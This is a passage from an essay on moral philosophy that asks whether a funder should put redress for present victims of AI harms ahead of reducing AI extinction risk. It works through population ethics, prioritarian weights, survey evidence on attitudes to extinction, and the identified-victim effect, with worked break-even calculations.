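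Neutrality about new lives is also hard to state without contradiction. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a well-being of 50, or the same child with a well-being of 70. If each of the last two outcomes is exactly as good as having no child, they must be as good as each other, yet the child is better off at 70. Defenders of neutrality usually answer that creating a person is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as not creating one. This removes the contradiction, but the funder then cannot assign future people a value of zero. If a world with 100 trillion more people is not comparable with one without them, option X may not be comparable with option P either.

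The other half of the asymmetry also causes trouble. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the 100 trillion future people would have a life so bad that it scored −10. Together, those lives would total −1 trillion points. Living people gain only 240 billion points from survival, so a funder who counted the miserable lives and ignored the happy ones would conclude that extinction was the better outcome, which hardly anyone who puts present victims first wants to accept.

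The funder could ignore the miserable lives too, but would then have no objection to creating someone to torture them. A more attractive answer is that happy lives can offset miserable ones but add no value beyond that. The miserable lives then no longer count against survival, and the break-even reduction stays at 1 in 24 million. Defenders of this answer still have to explain why one person's happiness can cancel another's misery but has no worth of its own.

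If happy lives count at full value, then some vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than 10 billion people with excellent lives. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Every position in this debate has some implication that most people find hard to accept, so a funder may reasonably remain unsure.

One way to handle the uncertainty is to weight future lives by one's confidence that they count. At 1% confidence, the break-even reduction in extinction risk is 1 in 7 billion, which is much closer to the longtermist's answer than one might expect from such low confidence. Critics object that this procedure makes the decision depend on whichever theory involves the largest numbers, however little one believes it.

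### What people say when asked Parfit's question

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about most people's answer in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

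They also randomly assigned some participants to altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and a fourth described that future as better than today in every conceivable way. The samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who had named existential risk as their most important cause.

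| Version of the question | British | American | Oxford students | Existential risk as top cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.*

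Parfit was right about most people's first answer. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The results from the altered versions support this, except that the effect of sterilisation in the American sample narrowly missed statistical significance. But participants may also infer from a reminder about the future which answer the researchers have in mind, and half the British sample thought the first difference was greater even with the reminder. Some of them may have considered the future and decided that unborn people lose nothing. The answers for a very good future show that many people care whether such a future happens, though few of us expect one without crime or sadness.

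People may also value humanity's survival for reasons other than the number of happy lives. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a small population that lasts a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. Someone with this preference could reject the longtermist's sum of future happy lives and still think extinction is worse than the deaths alone would make it.

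The American and student samples in the 2019 paper were replications of the British one. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, repeated the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad at all, but not Parfit's comparison. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said it would be bad, compared with 78% of Americans in 2019.

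In one American sample surveyed by Coleman and colleagues, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. When another sample had to rank eight issues, extinction risk came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American thought extinction was 5% likely within a century but would have to be 30% likely to be the highest priority. Coleman and colleagues then asked some participants to consider the death of a city of a million people first, and the required chance fell from 20% to 9.5%. Neither this exercise nor teaching people to calculate expected value changed their priorities. Coleman and colleagues suggest that such priorities may be relatively fixed, and that a preference for relieving the suffering of people alive now may partly explain them.

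### Large hypothetical numbers

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to how longtermists calculate. They argue that if one multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by "virtually infinite future generations", no present concern can compete, including respect for human rights. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they distrust the probabilities, which they call falsely precise. They also deny that the method is neutral, because it directs attention to "imagined catastrophes with large hypothetical numbers" and away from immediate harms that are harder to quantify. The method neglects dignity and justice, they say, because nobody can quantify them.

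These are separate objections, and only some concern possible people. Doubts about the probability of extinction apply equally to a calculation that counts only the living. The claim that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights is an objection to trading rights off at all, and it would apply even if there were no future people. Loi and colleagues concede more than many critics would, accepting that future individuals matter and that we should ensure a decent world for them. One can accept that duty towards whoever comes to exist without thinking it bad if nobody does, and Loi and colleagues do not say in their position paper whether they think it would be bad.

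Loi and colleagues also argue that longtermists neglect indirect dangers. Violations of human rights could erode democracy, and a weakened democracy might be unable to cooperate against threats to its existence. They admit that this needs empirical research. In the funder's choice, if possible people count, and redress for 1,000 people also made institutions trustworthy enough to cut extinction risk by 1 in 700 billion, that side effect would be worth as much as the redress itself. No one could measure an effect that small, so a longtermist cannot assume that option P has no value for the far future, and the ranking then depends on guesses about indirect effects.

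The number of future people is also uncertain because the risk of extinction may persist. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the higher one thinks this risk is, the less one should expect to gain by reducing it. In the simplest model, every century has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The future is then worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% per century and nearly a thousand at 0.1%. Saving humanity this century achieves much less if the same danger returns in every later one. Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth a hundredth as much when the risk per century is 20% as when it is 0.2%.

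Even if later centuries are more valuable, reducing extinction risk is worth less when the risk is high. If a century's value grows with the square of the time elapsed, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20%, and 49,950 when it is 0.2%. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a related finding by economists that a risk of extinction makes it rational to consume sooner, in case extinction comes first.

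At 10 billion births a century, 100 trillion people would take 10,000 centuries to be born. In Thorstad's simplest model, humanity can expect to last that long only if the extinction risk is about 1 in 10,000 per century. If the risk is 20% per century, the expected number of people born after this century is 40 billion, and the break-even reduction in risk is about 1 in 300 million. Counting possible people then makes option X about 13 times as valuable, compared with 29,000 times if 100 trillion people are expected.

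Longtermists can avoid this result if the present is a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon fall very low. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth only three. Thorstad considers whether such a fall could come from humanity growing wiser, richer societies spending more on safety or people settling other planets, and finds that none of these gives a good enough reason to expect it.

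But Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will itself end the time of perils by managing the other risks. This is a large gap when the argument is applied to extinction risk from AI. Humanity might face the danger only once, when it first builds systems more capable than itself, and be much safer afterwards. In that case, a high risk now is compatible with a long future. The likelihood of this is a question of fact, and people can accept Thorstad's argument without changing their values.

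### The case that counts only living people

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and put the risk of such a catastrophe at about 1.85% per decade. They base this on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics). Ord's figures for AI and pandemics include the permanent collapse of civilisation. On these numbers, an American alive today has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

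They propose a set of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, including vaccine development, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They assume that these would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and value the cut as follows:

- Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, because a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
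- The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life is $7 million, an estimate of what people will pay for many small reductions in risk that together save one life. This makes the cut worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces that to $646 billion.
- Americans already alive would receive about 80% of the years of life saved, worth about $517 billion.

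The measures therefore pass the test without counting foreigners or anyone unborn. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. The benefits would then be more than 20 times the cost, using the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%.

The estimate that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points is the weakest step in the argument. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking us to imagine many worlds like ours and judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, which they call a low bar. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion to AI, so the AI work could fail the cost-benefit test even if the measures passed as a whole. At their most cautious valuation, $10 billion would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 to pay for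 itself. Even if the AI work passed, that would not show that it should come before redress, which might pass a similar test.

Shulman and Thornley also avoid the longtermist argument because they think it "overshoots". If the loss of future generations were overwhelmingly bad, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people now for tiny reductions in risk. They might cut pensions and medical care, or build underground colonies whose residents would train to restart civilisation. Voters would reject such a programme. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should not press for it, and expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to achieve almost as much, since it would already justify funding the most effective measures. Governments could also pay for refuges out of what citizens are willing to give for future generations. At $5 per American, that would come to $1.65 billion a year.

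A critic who refutes longtermism therefore removes the factor of 29,000 but leaves 8 billion deaths. In the funder's choice, this changes the ranking only if the money would cut extinction risk by between 1 in 700 billion and 1 in 24 million. If the cut is larger, option X still comes first. To put option P first in that case, the critic needs a reason to give points that go to its 1,000 beneficiaries more weight than the same number of points elsewhere, or a reason not to add up the losses of 8 billion people.

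## Giving extra weight to people who are worse off

Many victims of present AI harms, including many of the Dutch parents and many of the people pursued under Robodebt, were already badly off. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, so they would give redress for these people more weight than the size of the benefit alone would justify. How much more depends on who counts as worse off and on a choice of weights that evidence cannot settle. People killed by AI, especially children, might also count as worse off.

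### Parfit's view and the formula for it

Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (2000), which began as a lecture in 1991, brought the view to prominence. Parfit took up a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a parent of two children must decide where to live. The healthy child would be better off in the suburbs, and the other, who has a serious health condition, would be better off in the city, close to treatment. Parfit gave the healthy child a well-being score of 25 in the suburbs and 20 in the city, and the ill child a score of 9 in the suburbs and 10 in the city. A utilitarian, who gives equal benefits equal weight whoever receives them, would choose the suburbs, where the total is 34, compared with 30 in the city. A prioritarian may choose the city, because one point for the ill child could matter more than five for the healthy one.

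Parfit held that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". This priority depends on how badly their own lives are going, not on how they compare with other people. People at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a benefit to a wrongly accused parent matters more because that parent's life is going badly, and would matter just as much if nobody else's life were going better. He thought that large enough benefits to better-off people could outweigh smaller benefits to worse-off people, and that we have to use our judgement about how large is enough.

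Later writers expressed the view as a formula. Take each person's lifetime well-being, *w*, apply a function *g* to it, and add up the results for everyone. *g* always rises with *w*, but by less and less, so a point of well-being adds more when it goes to someone at a low level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), among rankings based only on people's well-being, only this kind satisfies three conditions. First, moving a point from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it narrows the gap between them. Second, people whom a choice does not affect make no difference to the ranking. Without this condition, the case for compensating Robodebt's victims could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Third, if one outcome is better than another, it remains better after sufficiently small changes in everyone's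 well-being.

We still have to choose *g*. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, use the Atkinson family of functions, in which a single parameter, γ (gamma), sets the strength of the priority:

*g*(*w*) = *w*^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or ln *w* when γ = 1.

If one person is *K* times as well off as another, a point for the worse-off person counts *K*^γ times as much. The 1,000 people in the funder's choice start at 20. A point for one of them counts the same as a point for someone at 40 if γ = 0, twice as much if γ = 1, where *g* is ln *w*, and four times as much if γ = 2, where *g* is −1/*w*. On Parfit's numbers, Nagel's parent should choose the suburbs at γ = 1 and, by a very small margin, the city at γ = 2. Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* (2024), calls γ = 2 a moderate degree of priority.

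Readers can find a γ that fits their convictions by imagining taking a little well-being from someone at a well-being level of 40 and giving it to someone at 20, with some lost in the transfer. Someone who would approve as long as at least half arrives has a γ of about 1, and someone who would accept as little as a quarter has a γ of about 2. This is a judgement about fairness between people, and Adler and Treich warn against confusing it with risk aversion, which concerns how individuals gamble with their own money.

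### The funder's choice with weights

Option P, redress, raises 1,000 people from 20 to 30. Option X cuts by *d* the chance that 8 billion people end up with 40 instead of 70. Judged ex post, we apply *g* to what each person has in each possible outcome and only then allow for the probabilities. With ln *w*, the values are:

- Option P: 1,000 × (ln 30 − ln 20) = 405.
- Option X: *d* × 8 billion × (ln 70 − ln 40) = *d* × 4.48 billion.

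The break-even reduction is therefore about 1 in 11 million, compared with 1 in 24 million without weights. With −1/*w*, option P is worth 16.7 and option X is worth *d* × 85.7 million, so the break-even reduction is about 1 in 5 million.

The ex ante method calculates each person's expected well-being first and then applies *g* to it. If extinction is unlikely, everyone's expected total is close to 70, and option X raises it by 30 × *d*. With ln *w*, an extra point for someone at 70 has a weight of 1/70, so option X is worth *d* × 3.43 billion and the break-even reduction is about 1 in 8.5 million. The ex ante method favors redress more than the ex post method does, because it treats the 8 billion as people with good prospects, while the ex post method considers the outcome in which they die with only 40.

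These weights change the break-even reduction by a factor of two to five. The combination most favourable to redress, −1/*w* judged ex ante, gives 1 in 2.9 million, a change by a factor of eight. Counting possible future people changed the figure far more, by a factor of 29,000. Priority for the worse off could therefore change the choice in a close case, but a funder who expected option X to cut extinction risk by 1 in a million would still choose it under all of these weights.

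Much steeper weights would favour redress more strongly. At γ = 10 the ex post break-even reduction is about 1 in 16,000, and at γ = 24 redress for 1,000 people would rank above saving 8 billion from certain extinction. But at γ = 24 a point for someone at 20 counts nearly 17 million times as much as a point for someone at 40, and few people who put the worse off first have such a large ratio in mind.

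The result also depends on where the well-being scale has its zero. Suppose we moved the zero up by ten points, so that redress raised people from 10 to 20 and extinction left everyone with 30 instead of 60. Without weights, the result would stay the same, because the gains are the same size. With ln *w*, judged ex post, the break-even reduction would go from 1 in 11 million to 1 in 8 million. Adler and Treich suggest putting zero at or below the lowest level anyone has in the outcomes under comparison, because the Atkinson formula gives absolute priority to a person at zero and does not work for anyone below it. They add that this choice is also open to dispute.

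### Equality, sufficiency and absolute priority

People often describe concern for the worse off as concern for equality, but strict egalitarians think it is bad in itself that some people have less than others. Parfit's main difficulty with this view is the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one way, even though it would not help people who are already blind. A disaster that left 8 billion people as badly off as Robodebt's victims would also be good in one way. Egalitarians can reply that equality is only one value and that the losses would far outweigh the gain in equality, whereas prioritarians see nothing good in such a disaster.

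Egalitarians and prioritarians differ more in their reasons than in their rankings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we can rewrite any prioritarian ranking as a ranking by total well-being minus some measure of inequality. An egalitarian and a prioritarian could therefore agree about every grant a foundation makes. For a funder, the two views that give the worse off absolute priority differ more from prioritarianism than egalitarianism does.

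Sufficientarians think that what matters most is that everyone has enough. On one version, any improvement below a threshold comes before any improvement above it. If the threshold in the funder's choice is 35, the people whom option P helps are below it, and everyone else is above it even if extinction happens. Option P then comes first even if option X would prevent an otherwise certain extinction. If the threshold is 50, people who die with 40 are also below it. If we use ln *w* below the threshold and judge ex post, the break-even reduction is about 1 in 4.4 million. The ranking depends almost entirely on whether a person whose life AI cuts short counts as having had enough.

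Another view, which economists call leximin, gives absolute priority to whoever is worst off. Critics usually object with a case in which one pill could either cure a serious chronic illness in thousands of people or keep one person's headaches from getting slightly worse. If that person has the same illness, and the headaches make them slightly worse off than the others, leximin requires giving the pill to that one person. Adler places prioritarianism between utilitarianism and leximin. The prioritarian ranking gets closer to leximin as γ rises and closer to utilitarianism's plain sum as γ falls towards zero.

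### Who the worst off are

An AI that killed everyone would kill infants as well as 80-year-olds, so people's lifetime totals would differ, although we have so far treated them as equal. A child who dies at five has had very little of life. If we judge people by their lives as a whole, such children are among the worst off people there could be.

Suppose a quarter of the 8 billion are children who would die with a lifetime total of 10, and everyone else would still have 40. All of them would reach 70 if humanity survived. Without weights, option X is now worth *d* × 300 billion points, because each child would lose 60 and everyone else would lose 30. The break-even reduction is 1 in 30 million without weights and about 1 in 18 million with ln *w*, judged ex post.

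| Weights | Everyone has 40 if extinction happens | A quarter have only 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 24 million | 1 in 30 million |
| ln *w*, ex post | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 18 million |
| −1/*w*, ex post | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 14 million |
| ln *w*, ex ante | 1 in 8.5 million | 1 in 10.6 million |
| −1/*w*, ex ante | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 3.7 million |

*Break-even reductions in extinction risk.*

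If we judge outcomes ex post, giving priority to the worse off now favors present victims less than before. It changes the result by a factor of 1.7 with ln *w* (previously 2.2) and 2.1 with −1/*w* (previously 4.7). Making the weights steeper eventually counts against redress, because the children at 10 are worse off than the people at 20 whom option P helps. The break-even reduction is 1 in 16 million at γ = 3 and about 1 in a billion at γ = 10. Someone who gives absolute priority to the worst off and accepts these numbers should rank extinction risk first. If we judge ex ante, the children get no such priority, because a child with a small chance of dying still has an expected total close to 70.

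Adler's work on health policy supports this treatment of the young, though it concerns ordinary risks of death. Suppose a drug would give ten more healthy years either to a 20-year-old or to a 70-year-old. Many people would give it to the 20-year-old, and prioritarians can explain this by the fact that the 20-year-old has had less of life. Adler also simulated a small cut in the current risk of death for Americans of different ages and incomes. Among people with low incomes, a utilitarian values this cut 2.8 times as highly for a 20-year-old as for a 60-year-old, while an ex post prioritarian with γ = 2 values it 9.1 times as highly.

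Income also matters in the simulation. At age 60, a utilitarian values the cut 2.3 times as highly for someone near the top of the income distribution as for someone near the bottom, because extra years are worth more to a person with more money to spend. At γ = 2, the cut for the richer person counts only 0.7 times as much as the cut for the poorer person.

The poor would be victims of extinction too, which people who contrast the concerns of the powerful with those of the marginalised sometimes leave out. In the version without the children, suppose that one person in ten is as badly off as the 1,000 whom option P helps, with a lifetime total of 20 if humanity survives and 10 if it does not. Without weights, this tenth of humanity accounts for under 4% of the value of option X. With −1/*w*, judged ex post, it accounts for about a third, and including it lowers the break-even reduction from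 1 in 5 million to 1 in 7 million. Redress still does better than it would without weights, because it goes entirely to people with a lifetime total of 20, whereas most of the people whom option X protects are better off.

All these calculations use lifetime well-being. Parfit distinguished people who are worse off over their whole lives from people who are worse off at a particular time, and both from people with the most urgent needs. For example, one programme might slightly relieve a painful illness of the rich while another pays for seaside holidays for the poor, and everyone involved might prefer the holiday to the relief. Anyone who still thinks the illness should come first is giving priority to urgent need rather than to people whose lives are worse. Parfit did not find that absurd, but he set it aside as a different view.

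The choice between the momentary and lifetime views affects which victims of present harms get priority. A well-paid surgeon who spends a night in a cell after a false facial-recognition match is very badly off that night but well off over a lifetime. Freeing the surgeon therefore gets a great deal of extra weight on the momentary view and hardly any on the lifetime view. Data workers with low pay and lasting psychological injuries may qualify for extra weight on both views.

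A momentary prioritarian has to decide how well off the dead are before deciding how bad extinction would be. If AI kills someone at 30 who might have been comfortable at 50, saving the year at 50 looks like a benefit to a comfortable person. But if a dead person counts as having zero wellbeing, every lost year is a loss to someone at the very bottom.

Some people will be born whatever the funder does. Adler and Treich show that if these people will be better off than people now, prioritarians give less weight than utilitarians to harm done to them. At γ = 1, a point for someone at 90 counts as much as two ninths of a point for someone at 20, and at γ = 2, as much as about a twentieth. This weighting is a reason to help the badly off now if AI will make most of our descendants rich, but it favours preventing their poverty if AI would leave many of them poor.

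Uncertainty about a later generation's resources also affects how much a prioritarian would save for it. In Adler and Treich's model of this choice, an ex ante prioritarian saves less than a utilitarian under fairly general conditions. To guard against the chance that the later generation will be poor, an ex post prioritarian saves more than an ex ante one and, if averse enough to inequality, more than a utilitarian.

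### A risk that falls on one person

The choice between ex ante and ex post has kept affecting the results, and it is also at the centre of the best-known objection to prioritarianism, which comes from Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*. Suppose that a woman will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal chances, and must choose a treatment before she knows which. Her lifetime well-being would be:

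| Treatment | If the impairment is severe | If it is slight | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 |

If she cares only about her own expected well-being, she should prepare for the slight impairment. But an ex post prioritarian who uses the square root as *g* assigns 2.32 to the treatment for the severe impairment and 2.29 to the treatment for the slight one, and so recommends preparing for the severe one. Since nobody else is affected, Otsuka and Voorhoeve ask what could justify choosing the treatment that is worse for her.

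Now suppose that one person certainly has the severe impairment, another has the slight one, and we can treat only one of them. Treatment would raise the first from 2 to 4 or the second from 7 to 10. It seems reasonable to help the first person, although the benefit is smaller, because the two have competing claims and the first is worse off. Ex post prioritarianism applies the same weights to both cases. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that it ignores the difference between a risk that one person faces and a conflict between two people's claims.

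In the funder's choice, the objection affects option X more than option P. Each of the 8 billion people faces a gamble within their own life between dying early and living on, and reducing that risk for one person does not increase it for another. If Otsuka and Voorhoeve are right, the ex post method is unjustified in giving extra weight to people in the outcome where they die. A prioritarian who switched to the ex ante method for this reason would move from 1 in 11 million to 1 in 8.5 million, or from 1 in 18 million to 1 in 10.6 million if a quarter are children, which makes redress look somewhat better.

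Prioritarians have replied to this objection in several ways, and Porter (2012) rejects it in *In Defence of the Priority View*. Some apply the view only to conflicts between people, and use expected well-being when only one person is involved. Others hold that the weights are right even for one person. If a child could have a miserable or a happy future, it does not seem odd to think that a given benefit would matter more in the miserable one. Parfit later combined the ex ante and ex post methods in a hybrid view. Prioritarians can also question the assumption that a prospect's value for someone equals its expected well-being. If the risk of ending up at 2 is worse for the woman than the average reflects, preparing for the severe impairment may be better for her after all.

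Switching to the ex ante method creates another problem, because it can favor a policy whose result is certain to be worse by prioritarian standards. Suppose one policy tosses a coin to decide whether Lillian gets 70 and Maya 30, or the reverse, and another gives each of them 49 for certain. The ex ante prioritarian prefers the coin toss because it gives each woman an expected 50. But however the coin lands, one woman gets 70 and the other 30, which is worse than 49 each with either ln *w* or square roots. Adler finds this choice unacceptable and prefers the ex post method, though he grants that others may reasonably disagree. No prioritarian rule can both respect everyone's expected well-being and always avoid a result that is certain to be worse.

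A compromise is to find, for each outcome, the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be as good as that outcome, and then average these levels, weighted by probability. This rule agrees with expected well-being in Otsuka and Voorhoeve's one-person case. With ln *w*, it gives a break-even reduction of 1 in 8.5 million in the basic funder's choice and about 1 in 12 million if a quarter are children. Its drawback is that its ranking of the options may depend on people whom neither option affects.

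### When the number of people varies

Prioritarian weights work best when the same people exist whichever option we choose. If possible future people count, the weights can, surprisingly, favour option X. We use the square root for *g* here, which corresponds to γ = 0.5 and, unlike ln *w*, gives a usable number for a life at zero. When we count only people now alive and judge ex post, the break-even reduction is 1 in 16 million, so the weights favour redress. When we add 100 trillion future people at 70, it is about 1 in 830 billion, compared with 1 in 700 billion without weights, so the weights favour option X. This is because redress adds points to people who already have 20, whereas a new life adds every point from zero up, and the lowest points get the most weight.

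For the same reason, prioritarianism makes the repugnant conclusion worse. With square roots, 10 billion people at 81 have a weighted total of 90 billion, and 100 billion people at 1 have a weighted total of 100 billion. The second population therefore ranks higher, although its lives are barely worth living and it has less than an eighth as much total well-being. A utilitarian who adds up well-being would rank the larger population higher only if it had more total well-being.

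Prioritarians can avoid this by setting a critical level, *c*, above zero, so that a new person adds *g*(*w*) − *g*(*c*). If *c* is 60, *g*(*w*) = ln *w*, and there are 100 trillion future people at 70, the break-even reduction is about 1 in 38 billion, compared with 1 in 100 billion for the same critical level without priority weights. Giving priority to the worse off then favours redress again, but only because the chosen critical level discounts most of the wellbeing in the new lives.

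Parfit eventually said that the Priority View does not apply when different people would exist in different outcomes, and that such cases need other principles. Other prioritarians count only people who will exist whichever option we choose. Under either restriction, a funder can still make the weighted comparison between 1,000 wronged people and 8 billion living ones, but a funder who follows Parfit needs another principle to decide how to count the unborn.

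## Deciding whether identified victims outrank statistical ones

Prioritarian weights depend only on how well off people are, so an unknown person gets the same weight as an equally well-off known one. But part of the appeal of helping present victims seems to be that they are particular people. A parent wrongly accused by the tax office can be named, while the deaths that a cut in extinction risk would prevent are an expected number, calculated by multiplying the reduction in risk by the number of people who would die.

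The economist Thomas Schelling described the contrast between identified and statistical victims in 1968. If a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, many strangers will send money to save her. If people read that Massachusetts hospitals will decline without a sales tax and slightly more patients will die, hardly anyone will weep or donate for these statistical victims.

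Schelling proposed putting a value on small reductions in risk instead of on lives, and Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes relies on this idea. According to Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, Schelling hoped to avoid the moral problem of valuing life but made it harder instead.

Schelling's observation is about how people give. Whether they ought to favour the girl is a separate question, which no experiment can settle.

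### How strong the psychological effect is

Psychologists often cite the case of Jessica McClure, or "Baby Jessica", a toddler who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent her family more than $700,000. Small and Loewenstein (2003) point out in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* that the same money could have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care.

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known experiments, four studies with 544 people on and around a university campus in Pennsylvania. Each participant received $5 for filling in questionnaires and could give any of it to Save the Children. Some saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who was at risk of starving, and others read figures about millions of hungry people in Africa. In the first experiment, participants gave an average of $2.83 to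 Rokia and $1.17 to the statistical victims. When the researchers explained beforehand that people tend to react more strongly to individuals than to statistics, gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts to the statistical victims stayed almost the same, at $1.26. Across the experiment, the type of victim explained about 6% of the variation in donations.

In the third experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. Small and colleagues say there is no correct amount to give, so the only bias they can show is inconsistency, and they do not conclude that people give Rokia too much.

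Rokia differs from the statistical victims in several ways. She is one child, she has a face, and the appeal promised that a gift would change her life. Small and Loewenstein had earlier isolated one difference, whether the victim has already been chosen. In their laboratory game, players who kept their money could share it with players who lost theirs. They gave more if a draw had already picked the losers than if it was about to, although they knew the losers only by number. In a field experiment, people gave more towards a house for a needy family when they read that the family "has been selected" than when they read that it "will be selected". They were never told which family it was, so a victim apparently doesn't need a name or a face to attract more help.

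Later evidence suggests that the effect is small or absent. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis pooled 41 effects and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying victims and helping them, which explains about 0.25% of the variation in help. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) note that the three studies with the greatest statistical power found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

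Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same studies, corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and got a correlation of 0.002. They also repeated two of the Rokia experiments online with about 1,000 people and hypothetical donations. The type of victim explained 0.0% of the variation, with an upper limit of 0.3%. Majumder and colleagues repeated a different experiment from 2005, in which 120 people had been more willing to pay for a sick child's treatment if they knew who the child was. Identifying the child made no detectable difference among the 1,835 Americans whose answers they kept.

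Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* explains that the method used to correct the correlation can pull a real effect towards zero, so an estimate near zero does not show that there is no effect. Hypothetical gifts also cost nothing, and people may feel less when no real child is waiting. But the two replications do not depend on the correction, and both are many times larger than the experiments they repeated. Any general effect is probably much smaller than the gap between $2.83 and $1.17.

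The identifiable victim effect is a poor reason for people who work on extinction risk to dismiss concern for present victims. Even if the effect were large, people could feel more sympathy for someone and also have good reason to help that person first. The replications also make it less plausible that this concern is an instance of the bias.

### Why concentrated risk might make a claim stronger

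One possible reason to give identified victims priority is that each usually has more at stake. The philosopher Norman Daniels, who edited the collection *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015) with Glenn Cohen and Nir Eyal, illustrates this with five tablets. Alice is ill and will die unless she takes all five. Five other people have been exposed to the disease, and one of them will die unless each takes one tablet. Either use of the tablets saves one life, but they would save Alice from certain death and each of the others from only a one in five risk of death. If we judge by people's prospects before the outcome is known (ex ante) and compare people one at a time, Alice has by far the strongest claim. Daniels thinks reasonable people can disagree about how much this matters, and that public bodies therefore need a fair procedure for deciding.

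Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, gives the idea a theoretical basis in contractualism, the theory that Finneron-Burns applied to extinction. Suppose that a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and that we can use only one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed. Otherwise it fails and the child dies.
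- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whom doctors can already identify from their genes.

About 1,000 children die with either vaccine 2 or vaccine 3, but Frick thinks we may choose vaccine 2 over vaccine 1 and may not choose vaccine 3 over it. Vaccine 2 is a good gamble for every child, so we can justify it to each of them. We could not justify vaccine 3 to the 1,000 children on the list, who would die so that others could keep the use of a leg.

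This is ex ante contractualism. Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that T. M. Scanlon, who developed the theory, originally defended an ex post version. On that version, we know that vaccine 2 will leave some children dead, and their complaint is as strong as if we had known their names. Zameska discusses "Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss", a principle that some philosophers want ex post contractualism to satisfy. Anyone who accepts it has to treat vaccines 2 and 3 alike.

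Suikkanen also raises the objection that ex ante views make irrelevant information about identity morally important. If a sealed envelope contained the names of the children for whom vaccine 2 would fail, then on these views we could use the vaccine while the envelope stayed shut but not once someone opened it, although the same children would die either way. A health minister who wanted to use vaccine 2 would then have a reason not to look. Defenders of the ex ante view can reply that we can justify our acts to people only on the evidence we have, and that deliberately avoiding evidence is hard to justify to the children concerned.

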